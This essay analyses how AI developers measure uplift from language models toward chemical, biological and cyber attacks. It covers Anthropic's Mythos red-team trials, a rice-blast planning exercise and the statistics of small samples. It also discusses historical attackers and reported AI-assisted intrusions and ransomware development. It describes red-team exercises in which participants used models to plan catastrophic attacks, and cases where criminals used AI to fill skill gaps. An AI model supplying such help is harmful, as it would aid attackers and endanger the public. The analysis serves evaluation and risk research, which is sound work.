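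The model is equally reliable inside and outside the specialist's field, but it looks more reliable outside it, where the specialist ends up with more mistakes. Specialists could therefore think the model is especially good outside their field even if it isn't.

The model may still provide more uplift outside the specialist's own field. Suppose the specialist, unaided, would get 90 percent of steps right in their own field and 30 percent in the other. The model then adds 5 percentage points in their own field and 54 in the other. The specialist overrates the advice but correctly identifies the field where it helps most.

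The order of these gains can reverse over a whole plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all in one field, and a single mistake ruins it. With the model, a specialist in that field would raise their chance of completing the plan from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, a gain of 25 percentage points. A specialist from another field would go from almost zero to 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17, a gain of 17 points. A model can therefore help the least knowledgeable users most on each step and still add more to an expert's chance of completing the plan, so Anthropic's evidence for substitution and for complementarity could both be right.

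In the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others tended to carry the errors forward. The model readily revised its over-optimistic plans when challenged, so knowing when to object could also get the user a better answer.

The remaining errors may be getting harder for non-specialists to catch. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 sometimes invented citations, which anyone can discover by looking for the paper. Mythos 5.1 almost never did this, but it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found, which takes familiarity with the field to notice. Specialists' advantage in catching errors can therefore grow even as newer models make fewer of them.

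### Two trials with control groups

Anthropic measured the uplift from Mythos Preview in a virology trial. It asked PhD biologists with no weapons or defence expertise to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus using a published method. They had 16 hours over three days. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than a control group of six who had only the internet. A group of ten using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

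A trial that counted only successful protocols would have missed this improvement. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be:

Opus 4.6: (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.0003

Mythos Preview: (1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.007

That is an improvement from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 140, but a group of 12 would most likely have no successes at either rate. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. By the same formula, about 15 percent of protocols would have no failures at an average of 1.8. These figures are rough because real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols.

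Small differences between the groups may be noise. In an earlier trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to do the same 16 hours of work, which may have helped, or they may have been better biologists.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols alone, with a wider set of tools. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' 4.3. On this evidence, a PhD in biology added little to the written protocol, and a non-biologist who submitted the model's protocol might have done about as well. That would make the task similar to the cyber challenges that agents completed alone. But this result covers only writing the protocol, and Anthropic notes that carrying out this kind of work is difficult even for experts.

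In the second controlled trial, for Mythos 5, ten PhD chemists worked independently on plans involving a novel chemical agent. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Independent experts graded the results on the uplift scale. Anthropic reports that the model provided "significant uplift" over the control group, and that overall uplift was mostly moderate. The participants thought the model had substituted for expertise they lacked.

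With only three people in the control group, the trial could establish only a very large effect. In a standard two-sided test based on ranks, each person who had the model is compared with each person who didn't, which makes 21 pairs. The person with the model would have to do better in at least 20 of them for the difference to be statistically significant. Anthropic may have meant "significant" in its everyday sense.

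Anthropic also concluded that the model provided more capability to chemists who had more expertise and were better at eliciting its abilities. This suggests that the model helps people more when they already have expertise. The specialists rated its help above the level seen in the non-specialists' trial, but they had no control group. They may have drawn out better answers without gaining more, because they already knew more of what the model told them.

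### Biologists working alone, mixed teams and STEM Fellows

The participants who most resembled single-domain attackers were ten PhD biologists without weapons expertise. Each spent up to 16 hours using Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had judged even one plan to be both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and if the results were also distinguishable from those with earlier models. None of the biologists produced such a plan, and even the best plans had technical gaps. In some cases, a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise.

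Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the biologists might have gained a great deal and still fallen short.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the individuals with five three-person teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. RAND had recommended almost the same mix for its standard teams in 2023. Anthropic's teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the most in delivery and dissemination and the least in acquisition and production. All five teams chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps when tested. Here too, Anthropic describes no teams working without the model.

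The trials were too small for the failure counts alone to rule out a success rate that would be alarming for a weapon of this kind. If 26 percent of biologists like those in the first trial could produce a sound plan with the model, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all ten participants failed. With five teams, a success rate of 45 percent would leave the same chance that all of them failed. The true success rates are probably much lower, since graders found serious problems in the plans they read.

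For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used its own STEM Fellows as red-teamers for the first time. It doesn't report how many took part or what fields they came from. The fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent, following instructions similar to the specialists'. The model helped substantially with choosing a target and refining the approach, but the plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory protocols and operational planning.

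The fellows found that they had to use their own subject knowledge to frame questions that got useful answers, which is more evidence of complementarity. They also thought that the model challenged weak ideas. Anthropic was less favourable overall, concluding that the model extends whatever framing a user supplies and that "weak questions produce weak answers". Both views could be true if the fellows noticed when the model rejected a bad idea but not when it accepted one.

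Anthropic changed both the model and the participants each time, who went from individual biologists to mixed teams to its own fellows, so the results can't show how much more a newer model helps the same kind of person. It would have been more useful to repeat the trial for each model with ten individual biologists who used it and ten who didn't.

### Acquisition and operational planning

Chemistry specialists who tested Mythos 5 gave the clearest sign that a model could supply expertise in a field an attacker lacks. They reported that it helped with acquisition and operational security, covering "blind spots a scientific expert would miss". Biology reviewers also praised its help with procurement and secrecy. An attacker trained only in science would need this kind of help, and a panel asked only about chemistry or biology would not have noticed it.

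But the mixed teams, each of which had an operational expert, reported little uplift in acquisition compared with other stages. There are two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for an attacker who has no such colleague:

- The operational experts already knew what the model told them. The teams gained little because they had few gaps to fill, and a biologist working alone might gain much more.
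- The operational experts recognised that the advice was poor. The biology reviewers overrated it because they couldn't see its mistakes, and a biologist working alone would probably follow bad advice.

The results don't show which explanation is right. "Acquisition" may also cover different tasks in the two exercises, such as buying ordinary equipment in one and obtaining the biological agent in the other. The first explanation doesn't account for all of the teams' ratings, since they reported the most uplift in delivery and dissemination, which an operational expert might also know something about.

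The Mythos 5.1 results fit the second explanation slightly better. Specialist reviewers called that model very strong at operational tradecraft and logistics, yet the fellows' plans still had significant operational gaps. If the advice was as good as the reviewers thought, it should have closed more of those gaps. But the fellows may not have asked for operational help, and some of the reviewers came from chemical and biological defence, so they may have been well qualified to judge the advice.

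Anthropic could distinguish between the explanations by giving biologists the model without an operational colleague, then having operational specialists grade the acquisition part of their plans. A control group of biologists without the model would show how much of the plans' quality came from the model's advice. The organisers could also compare the biologists' gain with that of teams that include an operational expert, which would directly test whether a full team hides the model's help.

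### A decision that rests on a few experts

Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached the CB-2 threshold, which since May has depended on whether a model can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. It found the decision on Mythos 5 difficult. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances, but was too weak at generating ideas and recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's biology capabilities as a precaution.

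Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. They objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people, possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three in chemistry. They also criticised the lack of any published independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, whereas Anthropic had included an external panel from the consulting firm Deloitte for Mythos 5. The reviewers recommended recruiting more experts, developing new automated tests and giving an independent assessor access to the unpublished evidence.

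The worry about the chemistry panel was justified, because one person gave a 0 and the other two gave ratings equivalent to a 3. If one of those two had also been unimpressed, the median would have fallen from 3 to a low score. But adding experts improves the median's reliability only slowly. Suppose that 60 percent of all qualified experts would give a model at least a 3. A panel of three would produce a median below 3 about 35 percent of the time, and a panel of 15 would do so about 21 percent of the time.

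More experts of the same kind also wouldn't correct a blind spot they share. If virologists can't judge advice on procurement, 15 of them may overrate it as much as three would. Adding operational specialists would reduce this problem, but measuring how much the model helps less knowledgeable people would still take a controlled trial.

Users' impressions of a model's help were unreliable in RAND's 2023 trial, and forecasters misjudged the Active Site results. Anthropic's ratings come from people who know far more about weapons, but nobody has checked those ratings against measured uplift. The virology trial would have been a good opportunity to do so, because the panel could have predicted each group's number of critical failures before seeing the results.

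Anthropic announced its newest model of this kind, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision that this model also falls short of CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed that decision. He doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that overcame the remaining weaknesses. The system card passages he quotes describe "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that are only superficially relevant. Non-specialists would probably struggle to notice such mistakes.

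Anthropic's April rule, that a third of the experts should award a 4, at least specifies a number, but it depends on experts recognising world-leading insight, including in fields other than their own. A more direct test is whether people without a specialist can match people who have one. Anthropic ran such a test in a plant-disease exercise, which it considered the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2.

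## Specialist and generalist teams using the same model

Anthropic ran the plant-disease exercise with Frontier Design Group, an outside firm. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to work out how to protect rice from a hypothetical fungus. Some of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the others were general microbiologists. If the model could supply the knowledge of plant diseases that the generalists lacked, their plans should have been about as good as the specialists'.

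Of the studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to testing whether using a specialist team hides the help a model gives, because both kinds of biologist did the same task with the same model. OpenAI's 2023 trial also compared two levels of expertise, but it gave each group a different version of GPT-4.

### Why protecting rice can stand in for planning an attack

The fungus, *Magnaporthe oryzae*, causes a real disease, rice blast. In the scenario, it had been engineered to resist treatments that use RNA to switch off its genes. The teams had to design a complete and novel strategy for making rice resistant to the new strain.

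Nobody could use such a plan as a weapon, but writing one takes many of the skills needed to plan a weapon. The teams had to read a large literature, choose between designs, predict how an organism would respond and turn the result into a protocol. World-leading specialists are also as scarce in rice blast research as in many other fields, and a model must be able to replace such specialists to reach CB-2.

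A benign task also avoids several problems that affected the earlier trials. Nothing in the task calls for a refusal, so Anthropic could run the first round on the finished version of Mythos 5 instead of a helpful-only one. Leading specialists can take part without inventing a weapon. The organisers can set the whole problem, whereas OpenAI broke its biology task into five unrelated pieces for security reasons.

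The results may not transfer fully to attacks, and they could make attacks look easier or harder than they are. Rice researchers publish their work, but some knowledge about weapons is secret, so a model that learned from public text may be more useful for rice than for weapons. The teams also didn't have to hide what they were doing or obtain anything illegally. But a plan to protect rice has to leave a healthy crop, while an attacker can ignore many side effects.

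A plan that scores well can also fail in practice. In Anthropic's harmful-scenario trial with Mythos 5, every team's plan had critical gaps. Nobody tested the rice strategies in a laboratory or a field, so they may have had similar gaps that the graders missed.

### The two rounds

The first round, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, had six teams. Three had plant-disease specialists, including one world-leading expert on resistance to rice blast and another on the fungus that causes it. The other three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

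The independent experts who graded the plans estimated that producing them without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, with an average of 72.5. Each pair spent the equivalent of two working days. The average therefore implies a speedup of about 36 times if the graders had a pair of scientists in mind, or about 18 times per person if they had one scientist in mind.

Anthropic gives less weight to short exercises because models tend to do better on well-specified tasks than in real work, which is one reason it still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2. It also found that the model rarely went beyond published knowledge, and that when it did, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. That need is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had nullified the difference in expertise, unless general training in biology was enough to make the distinction.

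The second round, reported in September, used Mythos 5.1 and the same rice problem. It had two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and the specialists came out slightly ahead. Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists'. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

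Anthropic reports and agrees with Frontier Design's interpretation that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while the specialists kept a modest edge because they could spot small technical problems and steer the model towards alternatives. For example, the specialists noticed that giving rice several resistance genes can involve a trade-off if the genes act on connected pathways, a point missing from the model's output. Frontier Design doesn't appear to have published its own account.

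The small difference between the two rounds could easily come from the particular people involved, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was worse than Mythos 5 at helping generalists. Participants in Anthropic's September tests also generally used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, which the company suspects had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses.

### What the teams would have done without the model

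Every team in both rounds worked with AI, so the results measure the gap between specialists and generalists only when both had the model. To support its claim that the model closed a gap, Anthropic would also need to measure the gap without it.

Suppose that both kinds of team would score 7 out of 10 with the model. The following invented numbers give three possibilities for how they would have done alone:

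| | Specialists alone | Generalists alone | Specialists' gain | Generalists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speciality matters a lot | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The speciality hardly matters for this task | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody can do much in 16 hours | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A developer that tested only specialists would badly understate the generalists' gain in the first case, but not in the other two. The exercise can't show which case occurred, because all three end with the same scores.

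The first case seems the most natural, since a world-leading expert on rice blast presumably knows more about it than a general microbiologist. But the second is also plausible, because the rules required a novel approach, which may have stopped the specialists from using the solutions they knew best.

The participants' answers give some support to the third case. In the second round, seven of nine said that they could not have completed the task without the model. If the seven include the specialists, then both kinds of team would have had little to show after 16 hours without the model, and both gained a great deal from it. The specialists' advantage might have appeared only over several months. However, Anthropic doesn't break the answers down by expertise, and some of the seven were probably the language-model experts, who would struggle to write a plant-disease strategy unaided. The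 two who disagreed could even have been the two plant-disease specialists, which would support the first case instead.

The graders' estimates of working days don't settle the matter either, because they measure how long the work would have taken. A model could save specialists and generalists the same 70 days without changing which group did better. Such estimates are also uncertain, as Hinds's experiment with mobile phones showed. Language models produce long, detailed documents, so a grader who judges effort partly by length could overestimate how much work a plan represents.

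To measure the change in the gap, Frontier Design could give each team two comparable problems, one with the model and one without, in random order. If the teams working without AI need more time to produce anything worth grading, the organisers could collect drafts after 16 hours and again after several weeks.

### How much six teams can show

If all six teams in the first round had been equally good, two generalist teams would still have finished above every specialist team fairly often. For that to happen, both of the top two places have to go to generalists. There are 15 ways to choose two teams out of six, and three of those pairs consist of two generalist teams:

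3/15 = 1/5

So the result would occur one time in five by chance. That probability is for a single ranking, although the generalists led on both quality and feasibility. Leading on both by chance would be less likely if the two scores were unrelated, but graders who think a plan is scientifically strong will probably also rate it more feasible.

The calculation means that the first round is poor evidence that generalists did *better* than specialists. It weakens Anthropic's interpretation less, which was that the model had made the two groups roughly equal. To test that interpretation, we have to estimate how often the same result would occur if specialists using the model still had a large advantage.

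Imagine filling the places by drawing raffle tickets, with three tickets for each specialist team and one for each generalist team. A specialist team would then beat any given generalist team three times out of four. Generalists hold three of the 12 tickets for first place. If one of them wins it, they hold two of the remaining 11 for second:

3/12 × 2/11 ≈ 0.045

If specialists had this large advantage, the first-round result would occur about one time in 22. It would be around four times as likely if the groups were equal. With two tickets for each specialist team, the chance rises to one in 12, so the evidence for equality is weaker. The first round gives us some reason to doubt that specialists kept a big lead, but it is compatible with a smaller one.

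The second round adds less evidence than it seems to. With two specialist teams and three generalist teams, at least one generalist team will beat a specialist team unless the specialists take the top two places. If all five teams were equally good, this would happen 90 percent of the time. If each specialist team were three times as likely as each generalist team to take first place, and then second place if it hadn't come first, it would still happen about 67 percent of the time. These figures assume a single overall ranking, and a generalist team that leads on every measure is a little more impressive.

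The graders' failure to tell the submissions apart is also weak evidence, because there were only five submissions. A grader who knew that there were two specialist teams and guessed at random would identify both correctly one time in ten, so even a perfect result from one grader would not have been convincing evidence that the difference was visible.

Frontier Design would need about 16 teams of each kind to have 80 percent power to detect a gap of one standard deviation between specialists and generalists who both have the model. It would need about 31 teams in each of four groups, or 125 altogether, to detect that the model had *narrowed* the gap by the same amount, if separate teams worked without AI. It would have trouble finding 62 world-leading experts on rice blast. It would need fewer of them if each team worked both with and without the model. It could also use ordinary plant pathologists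 as the specialists, but the exercise would then no longer test whether a model can replace the very best.

### When every team submits the model's plan

When specialists and generalists produce similar plans, the generalists may have reached the specialists' level, or the model may have led both groups to much the same plan. According to Anthropic, both groups reported that Mythos 5.1 tended to converge on the same design however they prompted it, and that it didn't supply ideas they lacked.

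If the teams mostly edited a common design, their backgrounds would make little difference to the score, as with the software agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges. For a developer worried about misuse, this is no more reassuring than a model that teaches generalists to think like specialists. But teams that start from the same design also start with its mistakes, and only some users will notice them. The missed trade-off between resistance genes could be one of these mistakes.

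Frontier Design could check how much the biologists contributed by having the model write several plans by itself and mixing them in with the others. If the graders rated those plans as highly as the rest, the biologists' speciality would matter little because the biologists had added little to the plans.

Pairing every biologist with a language-model expert also complicates the comparison. The pairing was sensible, since otherwise a specialist who rarely used AI might have lost to a microbiologist who used it every day. But it means the exercise measures what a generalist can do with expert help in elicitation. Anthropic thinks that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models. A microbiologist working alone might have fallen further behind the specialists, who would at least have known which questions to ask.

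The experts may also have contributed more than good prompts. RAND's black cell, made up of people skilled with language models but not biology, wrote the best plan in the 2023 trial. It would be useful to add a team of two language-model experts with no biologist to the rice exercise. If that team did well, the result would apply to many more potential attackers than the generalists' result does.

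### The distance between fields

All the generalists had PhDs in biology. A microbiologist who has never studied rice blast still knows how genes work, how to read a protocol and what usually goes wrong in an experiment. The model only had to supply the knowledge a general microbiologist lacks about one plant disease, which is much less than an expert in computer intrusion or finance would need.

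In the earlier example of a ten-step plan, with a model that is right 80 percent of the time, people from a distant field had more to gain on each step but caught fewer of the model's mistakes. Adding a neighbouring field shows what happens in between:

| User's training | Steps right alone | Model's mistakes caught | Steps right with the model | Whole plan right alone | Whole plan right with the model |
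|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same field as the task | 90% | 75% | 95% | 35% | 60% |
| Neighbouring field | 70% | 50% | 90% | 3% | 35% |
| Distant field | 30% | 20% | 84% | 0% | 17% |

The further a person's field is from the one the plan requires, the more the model helps them on each step. Over the whole plan, the person from the neighbouring field gains most, at 32 percentage points, compared with 25 for the specialist and 17 for the person from the distant field. With these invented figures, a trial that used only scientists from the neighbouring field would overstate how much the model helps an attacker from the distant field complete the plan, and understate how much it helps them on each step.

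The table also suggests caution about the marginal gap in the second round. With the model, the specialist gets 95 percent of steps right and the neighbouring scientist gets 90 percent. Graders who gave credit for every sound step would score the two plans almost equally, and five teams would be far too few to detect the difference reliably. Yet the specialist's plan would be much more likely to work from start to finish. Frontier Design and Anthropic describe the problems that specialists caught as minor technical nuances, but a small oversight can ruin a plan if a later step depends on it.

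Organisers could measure participants' distance from the task's field before a trial by giving them short problems from that field to solve without AI. They could also show participants a few answers from the model that contain known mistakes and count how many mistakes each person catches. For a task involving rice blast, a general microbiologist might do well on both tests and a hacker badly, but a chemist's results are harder to predict.

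### New tasks in November

The Mythos 5.2 system card of November 2026 describes a similar exercise with two new scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals). In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a team with phage expertise submitted the report with the highest composite score. By itself, this is little evidence that the specialists had an advantage. If half of the teams were specialists and all teams were equally good, a specialist team would get the top score half the time.

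According to the same passages, no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams are harder to compare when all their scores are this low, as they were on RAND's harder hacking challenges, which almost everyone failed. If "so far" includes the rice exercise, then graders thought all the first-round plans were unlikely to work, including those of the generalists, who led on feasibility.

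Graders estimated that reproducing the new submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5, a September model that Anthropic judged only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Both figures are far below the 72.5 days for the rice strategies, but the tasks were different, so the difference doesn't mean that newer models save less work. Most participants again said that the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 for bacteriophages and 14 of 16 for rare earths). Some teams also had trouble with the software and tools around the model, which could have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to expertise.

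The two scenarios could help test how the distance between a team's expertise and its task affects results, since a general microbiologist probably knows more about bacteriophages than about rare earths. If the specialists' lead over the same generalists were larger on the rare-earth task, that would suggest that the model makes up for small gaps in expertise better than large ones. Replacing the microbiologists with computer-security or finance specialists would be an even more direct test. Because the tasks are benign, Frontier Design could recruit such people without teaching them anything dangerous.

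## Real attackers whose expertise had gaps

The organisers of the rice exercise chose the gap in their participants' knowledge. That gap may or may not resemble a real attacker's, depending on who attacks, and there are few past cases to compare it with. Biological and chemical terrorism is rare, and the best-known cases predate language models. Recent AI-assisted crimes are easier to study, but the people who committed them wanted money.

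### A virologist in charge of bacteria

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons, without success. The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row.

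The leaders of the weapons programmes were well educated. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry. Danzig and colleagues also profile a newly qualified doctor, an astrophysics graduate who had worked in a steel company's research department, a telecommunications engineer and a construction engineer. Many of the cult's other members had little education, according to a list of its leaders published by FAS, but the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves.

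On paper this team covered biology, but Endo had trained on viruses, and the cult was trying to grow bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, as reported in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemistry was more forgiving, because a properly trained person can follow a recipe. Even so, the cult's chemists made sarin in the laboratory but never got their factory to produce it.

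The biological programme did not come close to working. The cult brewed an enormous quantity of liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin, but one member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks the cult probably never had a harmful strain of either bacterium it worked with. Bleek also stresses that Endo lacked practical experience with bacteria.

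Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's leaders kept the work to themselves for secrecy, which cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. A language model might have helped. A cult can't easily recruit a bacteriologist openly, but it can put questions to a model in private, provided that the model answers and nobody is monitoring the account. A red team that included a bacteriologist would have missed most of this benefit because it would already have had the expertise.

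But one missing skill doesn't explain the whole failure. Bleek lists several other obstacles that would probably have stopped the cult even if it had had that skill. It had to obtain a harmful strain, grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread the product effectively. Suppose the cult had a 0.1 chance of getting past each of these four obstacles, and so an overall chance of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. A bacteriologist who raised one of the four chances to 0.9 would have raised the overall chance to only 0.0009. A less expert adviser who raised all four to 0.5 would have raised it to 0.0625, which is 625 times the original. With invented numbers like these, a model's breadth helps such a group much more than its depth in any one field, and a test confined to one field would not measure that breadth.

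Bad management was another weakness. The people in charge were poorly placed to judge the science, and the leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. A model's answers might have shown them that a project was not going to work. Those answers might also have supported the bad idea, as Mythos Preview's sometimes did with the biologists in Anthropic's trial.

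The cult also had more money and time than any participant in an AI trial. It spent millions of dollars and kept returning to these weapons between 1990 and 1995, despite accidents and repeated failures. Anthropic's participants had 16 hours. A model's help could matter less to people who have years to correct their own mistakes, or it could matter more because they would have time to act on the advice.

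### The anthrax letters of 2001

The suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, had no obvious gap in the field that mattered most. The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. Ivins took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors could file charges, so no court tested that conclusion (The Black Vault, *Amerithrax Investigation*).

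Government Technology reported that prosecutors described Ivins as one of a handful of scientists who could make spores as concentrated and pure as those in the letters, and said the spores came from a flask in his care. A National Academies review paid particular attention to how hard it was to quantify the strength of that link. Ivins had helped analyse one of the letters. In a report published by PBS, he wrote that the spores were not "garage" spores and that they suggested professional manufacture.

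If the Justice Department was right about who mailed the anthrax letters, a leading specialist is the correct stand-in for this attacker, and a model would have taught him little about anthrax. Nobody knows what expertise he lacked in other fields. Mailing letters took no special skill in dispersal, but a more destructive attack might have required help with work outside microbiology.

Novices also carry out attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Biohacker* cites an actress and housewife from Texas who pleaded guilty to sending poisoned letters in 2013. The article concludes that a low level of technical knowledge did not prevent the deployment of a weapon of mass destruction, but that description overstates the attack, since the letters killed nobody.

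### Criminals who got the missing skills from AI

Investigators of AI-assisted crime can sometimes see what the AI contributed by reading the attacker's own files. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes one such case. In the five weeks from 11 January 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, apparently for money.

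AWS rated the intruder's own ability as low to medium. The intruder could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, and used at least two commercial AI services for the rest, including planning, programming and writing reports. The intruder had so much custom software that AWS would normally have attributed it to a well-resourced team.

The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the intruder struggled when a network didn't match the plan. They could not repair a failed attempt or think of another way in. When they met decent defences, they moved on to an easier victim. They still stole complete sets of login details from several organisations and targeted backups, which AWS considers a possible preparation for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

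The AI therefore substituted for skill in programming and planning, but not for the judgement needed when a plan fails. It also let one person attack many targets, which most uplift trials can't measure. Suppose an intruder can get into one network in 100, with or without AI, and AI raises the number they can try from 100 to 10,000. The number of victims then rises from one to 100, but a trial that gives each participant a single network would show no uplift. The number of targets matters less for biological attacks, where an attempt may take months and the attacker may not get a second one.

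Anthropic had described two related cases in August 2025. In the first, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The model also analysed the stolen financial records to work out ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. One user thus got help with both intrusion and finance, two of the three fields in the earlier worked example.

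A panel of professional hackers judging that model might have noticed only the first kind of help. But the finance step was not much of a barrier, since a criminal can always guess at a ransom, so the analysis probably made the crime more profitable but wasn't needed to carry it out. The criminal also may not have been a beginner at intrusion, since they gave the model standing instructions on how to operate.

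The second case is a clearer example of an attacker who lacked expertise in one field. The criminal sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 and knew how to package and market it, but Anthropic judged that this person could not have built or repaired the core of the product without Claude. The buyers got a working tool without using a model themselves, so a trial that gave them a model would miss the help they had already received from one through the seller.

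### Attackers missing from the record

The firewall intruder is known because they left plans, stolen data and source code unprotected on a public server. Someone with the same aims and better security habits might not have appeared in any report. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models.

Known cases could make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are if investigators catch unskilled attackers more often. Suppose half of attackers are skilled, and investigators catch 10 percent of the skilled ones and 60 percent of the unskilled ones. Unskilled attackers would then make up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent, of known cases. A developer that recruited participants to match those cases would choose too many unskilled people.

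The record can also omit people who fail completely. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell when Aum sprayed what it believed was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Police collected samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the cult had given up in 1994, investigators might never have discovered its biological programme.

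### Whether to measure novices or the partly skilled

Developers have mostly worried about people with little training. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic said its evaluations focused on non-experts and cited trials in which people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet.

Critics of the focus on novices think it gives a warning too late. Someone who already knows part of the work may be stuck on one procedure, one piece of equipment or one unfamiliar field. A model that can help with that one problem makes the person dangerous well before it can guide a complete beginner through all of the work. If a developer waits until novices succeed in a laboratory trial, people with partial expertise may have been benefiting for years. The critics point out that neither Aum's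 scientists nor the suspected author of the 2001 letters was a novice.

Defenders of novice trials respond that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to cause mass harm given the opportunity, there are 300 such people among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. The first group is 1,500 times as large, so it is the greater danger unless an expert is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II* similarly attributes most of the risk to the many people who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

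The calculation depends on the assumption that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want mass harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes they are more likely to attempt it. Righetti models individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and puts the yearly rate of attempts at about 0.3 per million among capable people with laboratory biology PhDs, 0.03 per million among capable science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million among other capable people. If experts are 30 times as likely to try as the general public, the advantage in numbers falls from 1,500 to 50.

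Righetti also estimates how many people in each group could make such a virus, now and with a future AI that coaches users in both laboratory work and operational planning. Multiplying the number of people, the share who are able and the rate of attempts gives a rough number of capable attempts per century:

| Training | People | Able without AI | Able with AI | Attempts without AI | Attempts with AI |
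|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Science or engineering degree | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.6 | 13.2 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2 | 4.0 |

On these figures, people with PhDs account for about half of the danger without AI. With AI, they account for less than a tenth and graduates with some scientific training account for about 70 percent, even though the PhDs' ability rises by more percentage points. Part of the graduates' increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the coaching would double the rate of attempts in both less trained groups.

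The table counts attempts without subtracting those that police or anything else would stop, and its figures are rounded central estimates with very wide ranges. In Righetti's own simulations, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused in this way is 0.15 percent without such an AI and about 1 percent with it, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

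The critics could accept all of this and still want to test partly skilled people first, to get an early warning. How early that warning would come depends on how long novices take to catch up. In cyber tasks they may catch up quickly, since AI agents completed RAND's challenges less than a year after the chatbots in its trial came out. They may take longer in biology, where they still have to do the laboratory work themselves.

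Both sides tend to picture one person acting alone. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, who complain that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects groups and states. Aum's case supports their complaint, because its members had different gaps in expertise and it had enough money to pursue several weapons at once.

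### How numbers trade off against skill

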